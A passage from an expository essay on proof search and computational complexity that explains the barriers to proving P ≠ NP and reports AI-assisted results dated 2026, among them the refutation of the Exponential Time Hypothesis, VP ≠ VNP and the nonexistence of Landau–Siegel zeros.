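3. Suppose F has no satisfying assignment. Then, for a suitably modified R, every refutation is exponentially long, if there is one at all.
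4. An algorithm that found near-shortest refutations could therefore solve SAT. We would run it on R for a limited time and see whether a refutation came out.

Step 2 resembles how ZFC proves that it contains no contradiction of at most n symbols. Step 3 is the difficult part.

Stronger proof systems have shorter proofs, but those can be harder to find. Maria Luisa Bonet, Toniann Pitassi and Ran Raz showed in 2000 that no fast algorithm finds near-shortest proofs in Frege systems, assuming that certain products of two primes are hard to factor. These results concern the worst case. The formulas that Atserias and Müller used describe refutations of other formulas, and such formulas rarely come up in practical SAT solving.

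### The argument from complexity

Before computers existed, some logicians thought that an algorithm for deciding provability would trivialise their subject. Heinrich Behmann said in a 1921 lecture that it would turn mathematics into "one enormous triviality". Church and Turing later showed that no such algorithm exists, but people still hoped for programs that would work well enough in practice. In 1958, as Dean and Naibo recall, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. The Lighthill Report, an influential 1973 review of AI research, described theorem proving as an area where the combinatorial explosion had disappointed hopes.

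Michael Rabin offered a theoretical explanation for this disappointment in a 1974 address, *Theoretical Impediments to Artificial Intelligence*. From Fischer and Rabin's lower bound for Presburger arithmetic, he concluded that a general-purpose theorem prover would encounter impractically long proofs "very often, perhaps even almost always", even for rather short sentences. The lower bound guarantees only that some sentences of each sufficiently large length are hard, so it does not support "almost always".

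Dean and Naibo, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, give a more careful version, which they call the basic argument:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics. We can identify this task with deciding whether a statement is provable from given axioms, and the computational complexity of that decision problem approximates how difficult the task is.
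2. For many important theories, the decision problem has high complexity.
3. A problem of high complexity is inherently difficult to decide in the general case with any hardware we can build.
4. Therefore advances in AI will not radically change the fact that settling significant open questions is inherently difficult.

AI has done well on other problems that people thought intractable, such as board games and protein folding. Dean and Naibo reply that provability is different because it is complete for its complexity class, so a general solution would also solve every other problem in the class. They say this is presumably not true of the other tasks. But Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n-by-n board is also complete for a class, exponential time. Chess programs still beat every human because people play on an 8-by-8 board, and the theorem concerns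 what happens as n grows.

Dean and Naibo added four observations about what automation had achieved by the time they wrote:

- It had not settled any question that mathematicians would usually regard as significant, such as those on the list of Millennium Prize Problems.
- This seemed to reflect limits in principle on the methods and on the hardware.
- The successes came mostly from variants of brute-force search.
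- The statements involved were of the form "there is a number that passes this test", so that if they were true, a brute-force search would eventually confirm them.

In 1996 William McCune's theorem prover solved the Robbins problem, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra. In 2016 a SAT solver settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. In 2024 researchers used a language model to write programs that found larger cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line.

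### How the argument fared in 2026

All four observations are now out of date. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), posted on 20 November, recorded AI-assisted proofs about two of the Millennium problems. The Riemann hypothesis had been the standard example of a significant open question. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that two independently written checkers accepted the Lean proof the next day with no errors.

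The Riemann proof is not brute force in Dean and Naibo's sense, despite its 17.4 million lines. They meant searches that the mathematical content of the problem does not guide, and this proof is full of such content. For example, Rubinstein's draft guide to it derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes and two estimates for related functions. OpenAI's earlier proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is an even clearer case. That hypothesis is weaker, but it still keeps the zeros away from the edge of the region where they could lie. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Alexander Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

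The observation about logical form has also held up poorly. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 results in OpenAI's release of 6 October, of which only 78 were counterexamples. Most of the others proved or disproved general statements. Logical form was never a strong barrier. No search through the numbers can confirm Goldbach's conjecture, but "Goldbach's conjecture has a proof in ZFC" states that some finite object exists, and a systematic search through proofs would eventually find it if it does. Dean and Naibo noticed this, and conceded that a system working more or less by brute force could in principle solve a Millennium problem.

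The theorems behind their argument are true. Provability in ZFC is undecidable, and some sentences of Presburger arithmetic have only enormous proofs. But the first premise is wrong, because the complexity of the general problem does not approximate the difficulty of settling open questions. The general problem covers every sentence of the language, including those that encode halting problems or exponentially long computations. Mathematicians choose a tiny fraction of these sentences, usually because they connect with something already understood.

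Dean and Naibo themselves pointed out that the argument treats provability as a problem with infinitely many instances, while in practice we face specific statements and want specific proofs. They also accepted that the argument might come to seem obsolete if automation succeeded often enough on the cases people care about. Repairing the argument would require showing that proof search is hard for typical questions of the kind mathematicians ask, but nobody has precisely defined that kind of question, let alone proved a theorem about it.

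Most open questions are still hard in the ordinary sense. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI counted 63% of a subset of 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems tried. But this measures what one model could do with limited computing, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use per result on average, and is not evidence of a limit that would also apply to the next model.

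### Landau–Siegel zeros

A proof that OpenAI published in October shows how long people can overlook a short argument. It concerns the question in Gödel's example, whether one number is a square modulo another. Fix a whole number d that no square above 1 divides, other than 1 itself. For each odd prime p that does not divide d, let χ(p) be 1 if d is a square modulo p and −1 if it is not. One can extend χ to all positive whole numbers and form the sum

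L(s) = 1 + χ(2)/2^s + χ(3)/3^s + χ(4)/4^s + ...

The zeros of this function determine how evenly the primes divide between the two kinds. The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis implies that none of them lies between 1/2 and 1. For about a century, number theorists could not even rule out a zero extremely close to 1, which they call a Landau–Siegel zero. Closeness is measured relative to the conductor q, which is |d| or 4|d|. They sought a constant c > 0 such that (1 − β) × log q is at least c for every d and every zero β between 0 and 1.

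Such zeros would have spoiled many estimates about primes and about quadratic number systems. Carl Ludwig Siegel proved a weaker bound, but his method gives no way to compute the constant in it. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) mentions many failed attempts to rule out the zeros.

OpenAI's proof has nine pages, according to the reference list in Kerr (2026), *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros*, or eight according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案* (2026). Banks (2026), in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*, wrote out every step and showed that c = 0.003 works. Kerr, who had seen a draft of Banks's paper, then found a simpler version:

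1. Suppose that β is extremely close to 1. A classical inequality then implies that χ(p) = −1 for nearly all primes p up to a large power of q.
2. Consider the numbers θ = n₁ + n₂√d + n₃√2 + n₄√(2d), where each of n₁ to n₄ runs from 0 to N − 1. If χ(p) = −1, then θ^p leaves the same remainder modulo p as a copy of θ with the sign of √d reversed. For some primes the sign of √2 is reversed as well.
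3. Evaluate polynomials in three variables at θ and its two altered copies. Step 2 restricts the possible remainders so much that there are more polynomials with small coefficients than patterns of remainders. By the pigeonhole principle, two different polynomials have the same remainders at all N⁴ points, modulo a huge product P of powers of these primes.
4. The difference between the two polynomials is a multiple of P at every point. It is also too small to be a multiple of P other than 0, so it is 0 at every point.
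5. David Masser proved in 1981 that a nonzero polynomial that is 0 at all these points has degree at least ((N − 1)/3)^(4/3). This one has at most half that degree, which is a contradiction.

Ifeng reports that Kerr's paper is six pages long and that Ben Green of Oxford shortened the argument to five. Guo (2026), in *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros*, improved the constant to 1/100 without complex analysis. Guo also points out that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis already implies a stronger bound, so the short argument is now more interesting for its method than for its conclusion.

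Kerr's proof uses nothing newer than Masser's 1981 theorem, so in principle a number theorist could have written it 45 years ago. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician quoted by Ifeng, asked why nobody did. Part of the answer may be that the ideas came from different fields. Banks describes OpenAI's argument as a kind familiar from transcendence theory, the study of numbers that satisfy no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Specialists in zeros of L-functions had no particular reason to look there.

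Jared Duker Lichtman, a number theorist at Stanford, suggested that the existence of such proofs is strong evidence that P ≠ NP. The episode does illustrate the intuition, since experts can check in hours a proof they failed to find in decades. But one example is very weak evidence about worst-case growth, and a machine did find the proof. It can't have tried every possibility, because at 2,500 characters a page and 100 possible characters, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ nine-page texts. The episode better supports the more modest conclusion that a problem may have a short proof from known ideas even when experts have failed to find one for decades.

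### Three hardness assumptions

Complexity theorists can rarely prove that a problem has no fast algorithm, so they often assume this for a few well-studied problems and show that other problems are at least as hard. AI systems refuted three of these assumptions in October 2026.

Two of these assumptions concerned problems that already have fairly fast algorithms. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and a simple method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. The assumptions were that no algorithm could lower these exponents. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995 by simplifying and strengthening a proof that an internal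 Anthropic model had found.

This refutes both assumptions, but the speedup is tiny. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n². Even if the new algorithm had no extra overhead, it would halve the number of steps only when n reached 2¹²⁵⁰, or about 10³⁷⁶.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerned 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition in the formula involves at most three variables. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a 1985 algorithm whose running time grows like 1.618ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. For 100 variables, this reduces the number of steps from about 10³⁰ to about 10²¹. ETH was the assumption that such improvements have a limit, so that for some fixed ε > 0, every algorithm takes at least 2^(εn) steps in the worst case.

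An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample on 16 October, producing 14 million tokens (fragments of text) without human input. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes the resulting algorithm, which also counts the satisfying assignments and has a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI announced a similar result on 26 October. For every ε > 0, however small, there is now an algorithm whose number of steps is at most 2^(εn) times a constant and a fixed power of the formula's size. The constant and the power both depend on ε, and the constant may be enormous.

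The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) implies P ≠ NP, but refuting it would not prove P = NP. For example, a 3-SAT algorithm that runs in time 2^√n would refute ETH, because 2^√n eventually falls below 2^(εn) for every ε > 0, but the algorithm would not run in polynomial time, because 2^√n eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Atserias and Müller's theorem would also still hold, because it assumes P ≠ NP, not ETH.

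Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm does better than exhaustive search. The version in the main text tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^(10¹⁰) variables. Another version, in an appendix, tries every assignment for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the separate conditions in the formula). That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. Both versions therefore try every assignment on any formula that fits in a computer's memory. Later algorithms may lower the threshold, but the refutation of ETH doesn't depend on that.

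Even before ETH was refuted in October, SAT programs routinely solved formulas with millions of variables, because those formulas were far from the worst case. The refutation did not make any of the formulas that had defeated these programs easier. Its immediate effect was on other theorems. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk had shown that, unless a stronger version of ETH is false, no algorithm can compute the edit distance between two texts of length n (the number of single-letter changes that turn one into the other) in substantially fewer than n² steps. Refuting ETH also refuted that stronger version, so their theorem no longer gives any reason to think that edit distance is hard to compute, although it may be.

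The same applies to searching for proofs. One could translate "this statement has a proof of at most 20,000 symbols" into a 3-SAT formula, but the formula would have far fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables, so OpenAI's algorithm would try every assignment. OpenAI's model found its proof about Landau–Siegel zeros without a fast algorithm for NP problems, several weeks before anyone announced that ETH was false.

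## Barriers to proving P ≠ NP and related lower bounds

To prove P ≠ NP, one has to show that no efficient algorithm solves SAT. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* that this means excluding even neural networks with every possible setting of their weights. A short proof can exclude infinitely many programs, as Turing's proof about halting does, but the familiar ways of excluding algorithms fail on P versus NP. Three theorems, known as barriers, explain much of this failure.

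A barrier theorem proves that no argument with a certain property can establish a given statement. For example, no one can prove that √2 is irrational using only facts about 2 that are also true of 4, because the same argument would prove that √4 is irrational, and √4 is 2. The irrationality of √2 is still provable, but the proof must use some fact about 2 that is false of 4, such as that 2 divides an integer a whenever it divides a² (4 divides 2² but not 2). Similarly, the barriers to proving P ≠ NP rule out certain kinds of proof, but none of them shows that P ≠ NP is independent of ZFC or any other theory.

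### Relativization

The oldest way to separate complexity classes is diagonalization, the method in Turing's proof. It shows, for example, that some problems take more than n² steps. Let D be a program that reads the text of a program p, of length n, simulates p on that text for a little over n² steps, and gives the opposite answer. D finishes within about n³ steps, but no program that finishes within n² steps gives the same answer as D on every input, because D gives the opposite answer when the input is that program's own text.

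This proof uses only the fact that one program can simulate another. It therefore still works if every program can consult an oracle, since D can pass p's queries on to the oracle. Arguments that still work when any oracle is added are said to relativize. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that no relativizing argument can settle P versus NP, by constructing an oracle A with which P equals NP and an oracle B with which they differ.

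Oracle A can answer questions about a game in which two players take turns to set the variables of a logical formula. The first player wins if the formula comes out true, and A reports whether that player can force a win. A computer can work this out with a modest amount of memory by trying every line of play and reusing the same space. In fact the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using an amount of memory no greater than a fixed power of n. P equals NP for computers with A, for the following reason:

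1. Take any problem in NP for computers with A. Each "yes" has a certificate that some program V can check quickly with A's help.
2. A computer without A can solve this problem in polynomial memory. It tries each certificate in turn, erasing its work each time, and whenever V would consult A, it works out the answer itself.
3. So the problem is in PSPACE, and one can quickly translate it into a single question about the game.
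4. A program with A can put this question to A and get the answer in one step.

Oracle B has a hidden list of strings, with at most one string of each length, and reports whether a given string is on the list. Consider the problem of whether the list contains a string of length n. It is in NP for computers with B, because the string itself is a certificate. But one can construct the list so that every fast program gets the problem wrong:

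1. Go through all the programs that have polynomial time limits, one at a time.
2. For each program, choose a length n greater than that of any string considered so far, and large enough that the program has no time to ask about all 2ⁿ strings of that length.
3. Run the program on n, answering "no" whenever it asks about a string of length n or more.
4. If the program concludes that the list contains a string of length n, leave that length empty. If it concludes the opposite, add a string of length n that it did not ask about.

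When n is 100, there are about 10³⁰ strings, and a program limited to n³ steps can query at most a million of them.

A relativizing proof of P ≠ NP would also prove that P and NP differ with oracle A, which is false. A relativizing proof of P = NP would also prove that they are equal with oracle B, which is false too. The barrier is serious because, as Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* in June 2026, the only way we know to handle polynomial-time algorithms in general is to simulate them. A proof can still use diagonalization if another step depends on how computers actually compute and therefore fails for some oracle.

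### Natural proofs

Around 1980 many researchers turned to circuits, hoping to learn more by examining individual gates than by running programs as black boxes. Polynomial-size circuits can simulate every polynomial-time algorithm, so proving that SAT has no polynomial-size circuits would prove P ≠ NP (*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, 2026).

Early attempts to prove lower bounds succeeded for weak circuits. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved that polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. Their method sets most of the input bits at random. This usually reduces a small circuit with few layers to a constant, but parity still depends on every remaining bit.

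In 1994 Razborov and Steven Rudich observed that this proof and others like it have the same structure. Each identifies a property that the hard function has and that no function with small circuits has. A function of n bits has a table of 2ⁿ values, one for each input. Razborov and Rudich called a proof natural if its property is:

- **Constructive:** a computer can decide from the table whether the function has the property, in time polynomial in 2ⁿ.
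- **Large:** at least one in every 2^(cn) functions has the property, for some fixed c.
- **Useful:** no function with polynomial-size circuits has the property.

In the parity proof, the property is roughly that fixing most of the function's inputs never makes it constant. This property is constructive because there are at most 3ⁿ cases to check (each input is 0, 1 or free), and 3ⁿ is about (2ⁿ)^1.6. It is large because nearly all functions have it. It is useful only against circuits with few layers. Proving P ≠ NP this way would require a property that is useful against all polynomial-size circuits.

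Such a property would break pseudorandom functions, which are a basic tool of cryptography. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and a small circuit can compute it given the key, but to anyone without the key it looks like a random function. The resemblance is remarkable, because there are so few keys. With 20 input bits, there are 2^1,048,576 possible functions, and a 2,000-bit key selects from at most 2^2,000 of them. A natural property would give the game away:

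1. Suppose we can query a function that is either pseudorandom, with an unknown key, or truly random.
2. We query it on all 2ⁿ inputs and write down the table.
3. We test whether the function has the property. This takes at most 2^(dn) steps for some fixed d, because the property is constructive.
4. If the function is pseudorandom, it has small circuits, so it never has the property. If it is random, it has the property with probability at least 1/2^(cn).

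The test therefore distinguishes pseudorandom functions from random ones well enough to count as a break. The test is slow, but the key can be much longer than n. Suppose the key has m = n¹⁰ bits and breaking the function takes 2^(m^(1/5)) = 2^(n²) steps. That is far more than the test takes.

If sufficiently secure pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that SAT lacks polynomial-size circuits. Unlike relativization, this barrier is conditional, but most researchers believe the assumption. The assumption also implies P ≠ NP, so if it holds, P ≠ NP is true but has no natural proof. The argument needs no assumption for the discrete logarithm, a problem behind many encryption systems, because a natural proof that the problem requires exponentially large circuits would provide a way to solve it with smaller ones.

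The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October does not remove this barrier. The barrier requires only that breaking the functions takes 2^(m^ε) steps for some ε > 0, where m is the length of the key. An algorithm that takes 2^(m/log m) steps is faster than 2^(εm) for every ε > 0 once m is large enough, but still much slower than 2^√m.

Diagonalization generally avoids the natural proofs barrier because it constructs a single function that differs from every function in a class, and random functions need not share the property that makes it hard. Arguments about gates often avoid the relativization barrier because they break down if a gate can be an arbitrary oracle. An obvious plan is to combine the two techniques.

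### Algebrization

By 1994 complexity theorists had an important result that does not relativize. It concerns interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power and access to random numbers questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may lie. In 1988 Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle with which some problems in coNP have no interactive proofs. Soon afterwards Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed that without an oracle every problem in coNP has an interactive proof, and Adi Shamir extended this to all of PSPACE.

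Their method converts a logical formula into a polynomial by replacing "x and y" with xy, and "not x" with 1 − x. The polynomial is 1 when an assignment of 0s and 1s makes the formula true, and 0 otherwise. The number of satisfying assignments is therefore the sum of the polynomial's values over all 2ⁿ assignments. A prover can convince the checker that this sum is N, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime:

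1. The prover sends a polynomial s in one variable, which should be what remains after summing over every variable except x₁.
2. The checker confirms that s(0) + s(1) = N, then picks a random number r and sets x₁ to r.
3. If the prover sent the wrong polynomial, s(r) is almost certainly wrong too, because two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d numbers.
4. They repeat this for the other variables, starting from the claim that the remaining sum is s(r). At the end every variable has a random value, and the checker evaluates the original polynomial there without help.

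For the last step, the checker needs the polynomial's value at numbers such as 7 or 1,000. An oracle accepts only strings of 0s and 1s, so the method fails if the formula includes oracle queries.

In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson studied the limits of this technique. The technique needs a polynomial, so they extended the oracle to one of low degree that agrees with it on 0s and 1s but also accepts other numbers. Roughly, an argument algebrizes if it still works when one side of the comparison has access to the extended oracle and the other only to the original. The theorem about interactive proofs algebrizes, although it does not relativize. But they proved that no algebrizing argument can settle P versus NP.

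The game oracle A rules out algebrizing proofs of P ≠ NP, because a computer with polynomial memory can also compute the values of a suitable extension. Aaronson and Wigderson adapted oracle B to rule out algebrizing proofs of P = NP. A polynomial in n variables with degree at most 1 in each has 2ⁿ coefficients, but a fast program learns its value at only n^k points. So some nonzero polynomial of this kind is 0 at every point the program queried but not at some string of 0s and 1s. Multiplying it by a polynomial that is 0 at all the other strings, then rescaling, hides that string from the program.

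At least one lower bound gets past all three barriers. In 2010 Ryan Williams proved that some problem in NEXP, the version of NP that allows exponentially long certificates, has no polynomial-size circuits of a restricted kind. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, and their gates can count modulo a fixed number. Williams derived this bound from a satisfiability algorithm for the circuits that is slightly faster than exhaustive search. If such circuits could solve every problem in NEXP, the algorithm would speed up all sufficiently long computations with certificates, and diagonalization shows that this is impossible.

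In November 2026, *A Little Derandomization* used the same connection to obtain the first superlinear lower bound on unrestricted circuits for E^NP, the class of problems that an algorithm with a SAT oracle can solve in 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c. The bound is proportional to n√(log n), and √(log n) is only about 4.5 when n is a million. E^NP is also probably far larger than NP.

### The permanent and the determinant

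In 1979 Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic version of P versus NP, in which circuits add and multiply numbers instead of combining true and false values. *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (Bürgisser, 2024) discusses the influence of his short conference paper. Valiant's problem concerns two similar formulas, the permanent and the determinant. In a square table of numbers, each way of choosing one number from every row without using any column twice gives a product of the chosen numbers. The permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products have a minus sign. For the table with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, the permanent is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10, and the determinant is 1×4 − 2×3 = −2.

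The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another does not change it, so we can subtract three times the first row from the second to get rows 1, 2 and 0, −2. The determinant is still −2, and the 0 means that only one product is left to calculate. For larger tables, this method (Gaussian elimination) avoids nearly all the products. It is no use for the permanent, which falls from 10 to −2 in this example. Naru News (2026), in *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture*, gives rough figures for the amount of work:

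| Size of table | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 | 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products in the full sum | 3.6 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 × 10³² |
| Work for the determinant, without division | 10,000 | 160,000 | 810,000 |
| Work for the permanent, by Ryser's formula | 100,000 | 420 million | 970 billion |

If the 1s in an n × n matrix of 0s and 1s show which of n workers can do which of n jobs, the matrix's permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job. Valiant proved that computing the permanent of such matrices is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

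VP is the class of families of polynomials that polynomial-size algebraic circuits can compute, where the degree and the number of variables are also at most polynomial. VNP is the class of families that can be written as a sum of g(x, e) over all strings e of 0s and 1s of a given polynomial length, where g is in VP. The determinant is in VP, and the permanent is in VNP. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, the permanent equals the determinant because −1 equals 1. In all others, the permanent is complete for VNP, so VP and VNP are different exactly if the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits.

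Lower bounds in restricted models have rarely helped show that the permanent is harder to compute than the determinant. *Depth Hierarchies for Symmetric Algebraic Circuits* (2026) notes that many such bounds for the permanent apply equally to the determinant, including a 2004 bound for formulas in which no variable is multiplied by itself. An argument that works for both polynomials cannot show that the permanent is harder.

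Since Walter Baur and Volker Strassen's 1983 work, the best lower bound for unrestricted algebraic circuits computing any explicit polynomial of moderate degree had been about t log t, where t is the number of variables. For the permanent of an n-by-n matrix, this is about n² log n.

We can also compare the permanent with the determinant by writing the permanent as a larger determinant. The permanent of a 2-by-2 table is the determinant of the same table with one sign changed, but changing signs does not work for larger tables. When each entry can be a variable or a constant, the best lower bound on the size of the determinant needed for an n-by-n permanent was n²/2, according to *The algebraic cost of a boolean sum* (2025). OpenAI raised it to a constant times n³ in October 2026 (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Anthropic's *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*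 gave a bound of about n⁴/log n for algebraic formulas, which are circuits that can't reuse an intermediate result. These were large improvements by the standards of the field, but all the bounds are polynomial.

### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that the permanent needs circuits larger than any polynomial. Anthropic's lower bound is 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's bound equals n^(c(log n)^(1/3)), whose exponent eventually exceeds every fixed number but grows very slowly. If c were 1, the exponent would be about 2.2 at n = 1,000 and would reach 10 only at n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The best known circuits have roughly 2ⁿ gates, far more than either lower bound, so the minimum circuit size is still unknown.

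According to Ifeng, OpenAI's bound also covers circuits that approximate the permanent to any desired accuracy, although the Lean proof covers only circuits that compute it exactly. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, the separation of VP from VNP uses a different polynomial.

Aaronson describes both proofs as a difficult "compression" or "shortening" step, followed by diagonalization. Arguments that combine the two usually work by contradiction. Suppose that the permanent has small circuits. Since it is complete for VNP, every other polynomial in VNP has small circuits too, so short computations can replace many enormous sums. One then defines a polynomial that no circuit of a certain size can compute. If the shortening is strong enough, it produces a circuit of that size for this polynomial, a contradiction.

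According to Fortnow, Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory that measures how the complexity of an algebraic object grows as many copies of it are combined. The proof splits the problem into two cases, using a rank argument for one and diagonalization for the other. In a typical rank argument, one arranges a polynomial's coefficients in a table and shows that a small circuit for the polynomial would imply fewer independent rows than the table actually has.

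Since 2001 the leading programme for this problem had been Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni's Geometric Complexity Theory, which uses symmetry and algebraic geometry. It met its own barrier when mathematicians proved that the simplest kind of evidence its researchers had hoped to find could never give a superpolynomial bound. The AI proofs are more direct, and they settle the question Mulmuley and Sohoni asked first, because Anthropic's bound also applies to the size of the determinant needed to express the permanent.

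Aaronson thinks the proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier because they use diagonalization. This fits the definition, because a polynomial constructed to disagree with small circuits need not have any property that random polynomials share. It is less clear how strong the barrier was, because the algebraic version, which two groups of researchers defined in 2017, requires pseudorandom polynomials, and there is less evidence for these than for pseudorandom functions.

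Relativization is more puzzling, because diagonalization usually relativizes. Aaronson suspected that something explains how the proofs evade an algebraic version of that barrier, but did not yet know what. A reader of his blog asked whether an algebraic version exists. If it does, the compression step is the natural place to look for the explanation, since that is where the proofs use the structure of algebraic circuits.

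### L = BPL

OpenAI's October release had already settled another central question about complexity classes, by proving that L and BPL are equal. L is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. That is enough to store a few positions in the input but not a copy of it. BPL is the same except that the algorithm can toss coins and need only be right with probability at least 2/3. For example, to check whether a path connects two places in a network of two-way roads, an algorithm can walk at random from one of them, storing only its current position. If a path exists, a long enough walk will almost certainly reach the other place.

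Omer Reingold showed in 2005 how to solve this problem in the same amount of memory without coin flips. OpenAI proved that the same is true of every problem in BPL, so L = BPL. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the theorem as L = RL = BPL, where RL contains the problems for which a "yes" answer is always correct.

Aaronson calls L = BPL one of the great conjectures about removing randomness "short of P=BPP". BPP is the class of problems that a fast algorithm can solve with coin tosses and no tight limit on memory. Replacing coin tosses with numbers that only look random is harder for BPP algorithms than for algorithms with very little memory, because a BPP algorithm can store all its tosses and examine them later. The best-known route to P = BPP depends on a circuit lower bound. Russell Impagliazzo and Wigderson proved in 1997 that P = BPP if some problem solvable in 2^(cn) steps,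 for a fixed c, needs circuits of size 2^(εn) for some ε > 0. But the best known lower bound for unrestricted circuits, even for problems in the larger class E^NP, is only about n√(log n).

L = BPL also leaves open whether L differs from P or NP. Proving that two classes are equal requires a clever way to simulate one kind of computation with another. It doesn't require a circuit lower bound, so the natural proofs barrier does not apply. Another equality followed in November, when William Hoza proved NL = UL. NL and UL are versions of NP in which the checker has very little memory, and in UL each "yes" has exactly one certificate.

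### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP was still open on 3 December, when Fortnow and *Quanta Magazine* discussed it. The VP ≠ VNP result is strong evidence that AI systems can prove lower bounds that human methods could not reach. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang, 2026) relays a *New Scientist* report in which Tom Gur of Cambridge said that the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, but Varun Kanade of Oxford said that P versus NP would still require new methods.

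Nobody knows how to derive P ≠ NP from VP ≠ VNP. In the other direction, if NP has no polynomial-size circuits, then VP ≠ VNP, though for some number systems the proof also assumes a form of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. One obstacle to deriving P ≠ NP is that an algebraic circuit must produce the right polynomial, and so the right value for every number. An ordinary circuit has to be right only on 0s and 1s, where x² and x are the same, and it can manipulate the individual digits of a number. These differences might allow shortcuts that no algebraic circuit can use.

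Fortnow illustrates the difference with two tests. We can test whether an algebraic circuit from VP computes a nonzero polynomial by evaluating it at random points, where a nonzero polynomial of moderate degree is rarely 0. The corresponding test in logic, whether some assignment makes a circuit true, is NP-complete even for circuits with only two layers. Fortnow also points out that the closest Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP is weaker than the claim that some NP problems have no polynomial-size circuits. The counterpart is that polynomial-size circuits with about (log n)² layers cannot count the solutions of NP problems, and VP ≠ VNP does not imply even this.

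Direct progress on SAT has been much slower. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (November 2026) proves that circuits for 3-SAT need at least about 2.43 gates per input bit. A proof of P ≠ NP by this route would have to show that the number of gates grows faster than every fixed power of n, and it would have to avoid all three barriers.

Fortnow and Aaronson disagree about how close such a method is. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but sees no viable approach to proving it, and compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon. Aaronson had lowered his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP. The next day OpenAI released a lower bound for matrix multiplication, which Aaronson had not expected to be much easier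 than P ≠ NP. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow's objection is more specific, since it identifies something that algebraic lower bounds don't provide. But it is also based on the methods we know, and few people had a promising approach to VP ≠ VNP a month before its proof.

Basu and Sabin reported speculation in late November that AI companies had made discoveries they considered too dangerous to publish. Aaronson was "virtually certain" that the companies had unpublished results in cryptography, but much less sure what these were. One rumour was of a fast algorithm for factoring, but even that would not settle P versus NP. Factoring is in NP but is not known to be NP-complete, so it could be easy while SAT is hard.

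## Barriers in number theory, fluid equations and algorithm design

Number theory, fluid dynamics and algorithm design also have barriers. In 2026, AI systems settled several of the questions these barriers apply to, so we can now check what we could infer from the barriers about the answers and the proofs.

### The parity problem

A sieve estimates how many primes a list of numbers contains. It uses only rough counts of how many members are multiples of d, for each d up to some limit. In the 1940s Atle Selberg discovered that these counts are never enough to prove that a list contains a prime.

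To see why, we can split the numbers from 1 to 100 into two lists by whether they have an even or odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 goes on the even list and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 on the odd list. The even list has 49 numbers and the odd list has 51. All 25 primes are on the odd list, since a prime has one prime factor.

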